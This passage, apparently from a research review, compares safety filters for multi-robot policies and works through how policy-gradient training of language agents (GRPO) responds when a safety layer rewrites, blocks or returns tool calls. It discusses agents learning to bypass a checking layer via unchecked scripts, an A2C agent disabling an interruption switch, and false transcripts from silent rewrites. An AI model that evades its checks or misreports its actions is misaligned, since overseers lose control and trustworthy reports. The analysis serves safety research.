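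The resulting policies had no collisions in 1,800 test episodes run without a filter, using robots that sense only their surroundings. The table compares these policies with those from CBF-RL, an earlier method that trains with a filter and adjusts the reward so that the policy can run without it. The comparison uses a scene with four obstacles and three robots that have momentum.

| | Episodes with a collision | Robots that reached their goal |
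|---|---|---|
| Copying the filter, local sensing | 0.0% | 93.4% |
| CBF-RL, local sensing | 44.0% | 11.4% |
| Copying the filter, view of the whole scene | 8.3% | 98.9% |
| CBF-RL, view of the whole scene | 67.3% | 12.4% |

The method is clearly better than CBF-RL, but it does not fully replace a filter, since its policies collided in 8.3% of episodes even when they could see the whole scene. Even zero collisions in 1,800 episodes is compatible with a true collision rate of about one in 600.

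Gadipudi and colleagues also prove a limit on how far a robot can cross its safety boundary if its speed can change instantly. When the policy's movements exceed what the filter would allow by at most ν at every step, the limit is ν/α, where α is a constant that sets how fast the filter lets robots approach the boundary. With ν = 0.1 metres per second and α = 2 per second, the limit is 5 centimetres, however long the robots run. A safety margin wider than that prevents a collision. But ν is hard to know for every situation the robots will meet.

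An alternative is to keep the filter after training. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) warns that an agent may come to depend on its filter, but notes that this does no harm if the filter stays in place. Oh and colleagues also assume that it stays in place when they prove that a perfect filter does not reduce the agent's performance in the long run. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) treats dependence as an advantage. Its robots play against an opponent, and training with the filter teaches them tactics that avoid needless overrides. The paper calls using the same filter in training and deployment "critical".

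Gadipudi and colleagues removed their filter for a practical reason. With 20 robots, the filter needs every robot's position and plan and takes 16.9 milliseconds per step, a third of the time available. Their policy takes 0.6 milliseconds per robot and needs no communication. The problem is different for language agents because one company trains the model and thousands of others deploy it, with their own safety layers or none. Nobody can promise that the layer used in training will still be there in deployment.

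### How language agents get credit for a tool call

Many developers train language agents with policy-gradient methods, for which the theory provides no guarantees. Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, the simplest of these methods, on a choice between three options worth 1, 0 and −1. A mechanism mostly executed whichever options the agent preferred least. Evolution strategies learned to prefer the worst option and earned 0.55, while Q-learning ignored the mechanism and earned −0.46. REINFORCE did neither and earned −0.54, and its behavior remains unexplained. A2C, which learned to disable the switch in the grid, is also a policy-gradient method.

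A common choice for language models is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt gets a score:

advantage = (reward of this run − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes the text the model wrote in a run more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. In the basic version, every call in the run shares the same advantage. Suppose the bill-paying agent gets a reward of 1 for paying 40 of the invoice, the most the budget allows, and 0 otherwise. The following cases are calculations, not experimental results.

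If the agent's call is silently rewritten but the original is kept on record, a proposal of 70 becomes a payment of 40 and earns a reward of 1, the same as a proposal of 40. If every run in the group earns 1, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing about the budget. In practice it may learn to ignore the budget, because looking up the balance adds a step that can go wrong. If runs with the look-up succeed 90% of the time and runs without it 95%, training favours skipping it.

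A silent rewrite also corrupts the training signal for honesty. The agent reports that it paid 70, as its transcript shows, but the ledger records a different amount. The report is sincere but false, so a grader with access to the ledger would penalise the agent for being honest, and a grader with only the transcript would reward a false statement.

When a silent rewrite replaces the model's call, the transcript contains a call for 40 that the model did not write. The policy-gradient calculation relies on each call appearing as often as the model would choose it. If the model would write 40 in one run out of a hundred but the transcript contains it every time, that call gets a hundred times its proper weight. Training on executed actions hurt PPO in the quadrotor experiments through a similar mismatch.

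Training a model on text it did not write is acceptable in itself. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning does this, and Gadipudi and colleagues trained their robots on the filter's answers. A developer could likewise use corrected calls as demonstrations, provided that the training code treats them as demonstrations and not as the model's own choices.

**Block.** If the layer halts the run, a proposal of 70 earns a reward of 0. If one run in a group of eight proposes 40, its advantage is about +2.6 and that of each of the other seven is about −0.4, so training moves the agent towards 40. But if all eight propose 70, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing. The reward doesn't indicate which action would have been allowed, so the agent can improve only if it sometimes finds one by luck. The negative advantage also applies to everything else in a failed run, including sensible steps such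 as reading the invoice.

If the call is **returned**, the agent reads that 40 is left, proposes 40 and earns a reward of 1. The group then contains successful runs even if no run got the amount right at first, which avoids the problem of a group whose rewards are all zero. But training also makes the first proposal of 70 more likely, because it was part of a successful run. The agent may learn to propose first and fix the call later.

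A small penalty for each rejection helps, but perhaps not at the start of training. The table uses a penalty of 0.1.

| Run | Reward | Advantage early on, when half the runs fail | Advantage later, when all runs succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right first time | 1.0 | +1.1 | +1.0 |
| Rejected once, then corrected | 0.9 | +0.9 | −1.0 |
| Failed | 0 | −1.0 | – |

The early group has two runs that were right first time, two that were corrected and four failures, while the later group is split evenly between right-first-time and corrected runs. In the early group, training reinforces a corrected run almost as strongly as one that was right first time. Once there are no failures, the same small penalty is enough to discourage the bad first proposal. A developer could also exclude the rejected call from the update, so that training reinforces only the correction.

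The penalty brings back the incentive that Langlois and Everitt describe. An agent that loses reward whenever the layer rejects an action can improve its score by obeying the budget or by paying through a script that the layer doesn't check. Throwing out every run with a rejection is no safer. Orseau and Armstrong warned that removing interrupted runs is likely to introduce a bias. Here the bias favors forbidden actions that the layer misses, because runs containing those actions stay in the training data and the agent learns to repeat them.

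### Training on a compliance score

Elkoussy and Perez used the rules from their enforcement experiment to train a model. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model with 4 billion parameters, using GRPO on 300 arithmetic tasks with 16 attempts at each. The tasks came from 15 simplified procedures that needed three to seven tool calls. The reward for a finished run was

0.5 × compliance score + 0.25 × correctness + 0.25 × e^(−d)

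Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format. The distance d measures how much the agent's tool calls differ from the ideal sequence. It adds 1 for each missing, extra or wrong tool and 0.5 for each right tool called with wrong arguments.

This reward gives more weight to procedure than to the answer. For example, a run that obeys 80% of the rules by weight, gets the answer wrong and omits one call earns 0.40 + 0.025 + 0.09, or about 0.52. A run that obeys 30% of the rules and gets the right answer by a shortcut, differing from the ideal sequence by four calls, earns 0.15 + 0.25 + 0.005, or about 0.41.

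The table shows the results on tasks that were not in the training set, with no safety layer in place.

| Test tasks | Correct answers, before → after | Compliance, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Trained procedures, new values (83) | 4.8% → 67.5% | 0.56 → 0.85 |
| The same, with extra calls added (100) | 12.0% → 46.0% | 0.62 → 0.77 |
| Procedures left out of training (39) | 7.7% → 46.2% | 0.63 → 0.80 |
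| Trained procedures, new tool names (39) | 23.1% → 61.5% | 0.65 → 0.77 |
| Full benchmark (360) | 13.4% → 57.2% | 0.56 → 0.78 |

On the full benchmark, the average number of tool calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1, because the original model had been repeating steps without making progress. The small trained model also answered more tasks correctly than the much larger Gemma-4-31B, which scored 50.8% without this training or enforcement, but only the small model had practised on simplified versions of the tasks.

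This is good evidence that a model can learn to follow rules without a safety layer, and that it will also follow them in procedures it has not practised. The evidence that the compliance score was responsible is weaker, because Elkoussy and Perez do not report a version trained on correct answers alone, and because the distance term rewards the model for copying the ideal sequence, from which they also derived the rules. They trained only one model, and their tools only do arithmetic.

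One result bears on the problem with blocking. On the hardest procedure, which combines nested loops with branching, the model got no answers right even after training. Elkoussy and Perez suggest that the score gives no useful signal when the model can't complete any part of a procedure. Partial credit for each rule makes this less common than pass-or-fail scoring would, but doesn't rule it out.

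The experiment cannot be used to compare rewriting, blocking and returning, because the reward came from scoring finished runs and the reported set-up involves no intervention during training. Other work on training with constraints, such as *GrammarRL*, does not compare them either. Elkoussy and Perez also rewarded correct answers, which may be why accuracy rose along with compliance, whereas Biagiola and colleagues' small model got worse at programming without its mask. A direct comparison would require training the same model under each response, removing the layer, and counting the forbidden calls the model then proposes.

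After training, the model still broke rules that carried about a fifth of the total weight on the full benchmark, so it would need a safety layer wherever a single violation matters. Training an agent on rules also makes mistakes in those rules harder to correct, a risk that Elkoussy and Perez say they did not study. If a budget rule wrongly rejects payments that a refund would cover, the company can fix the layer in an afternoon, but an agent that has learned not to propose such payments may need retraining.
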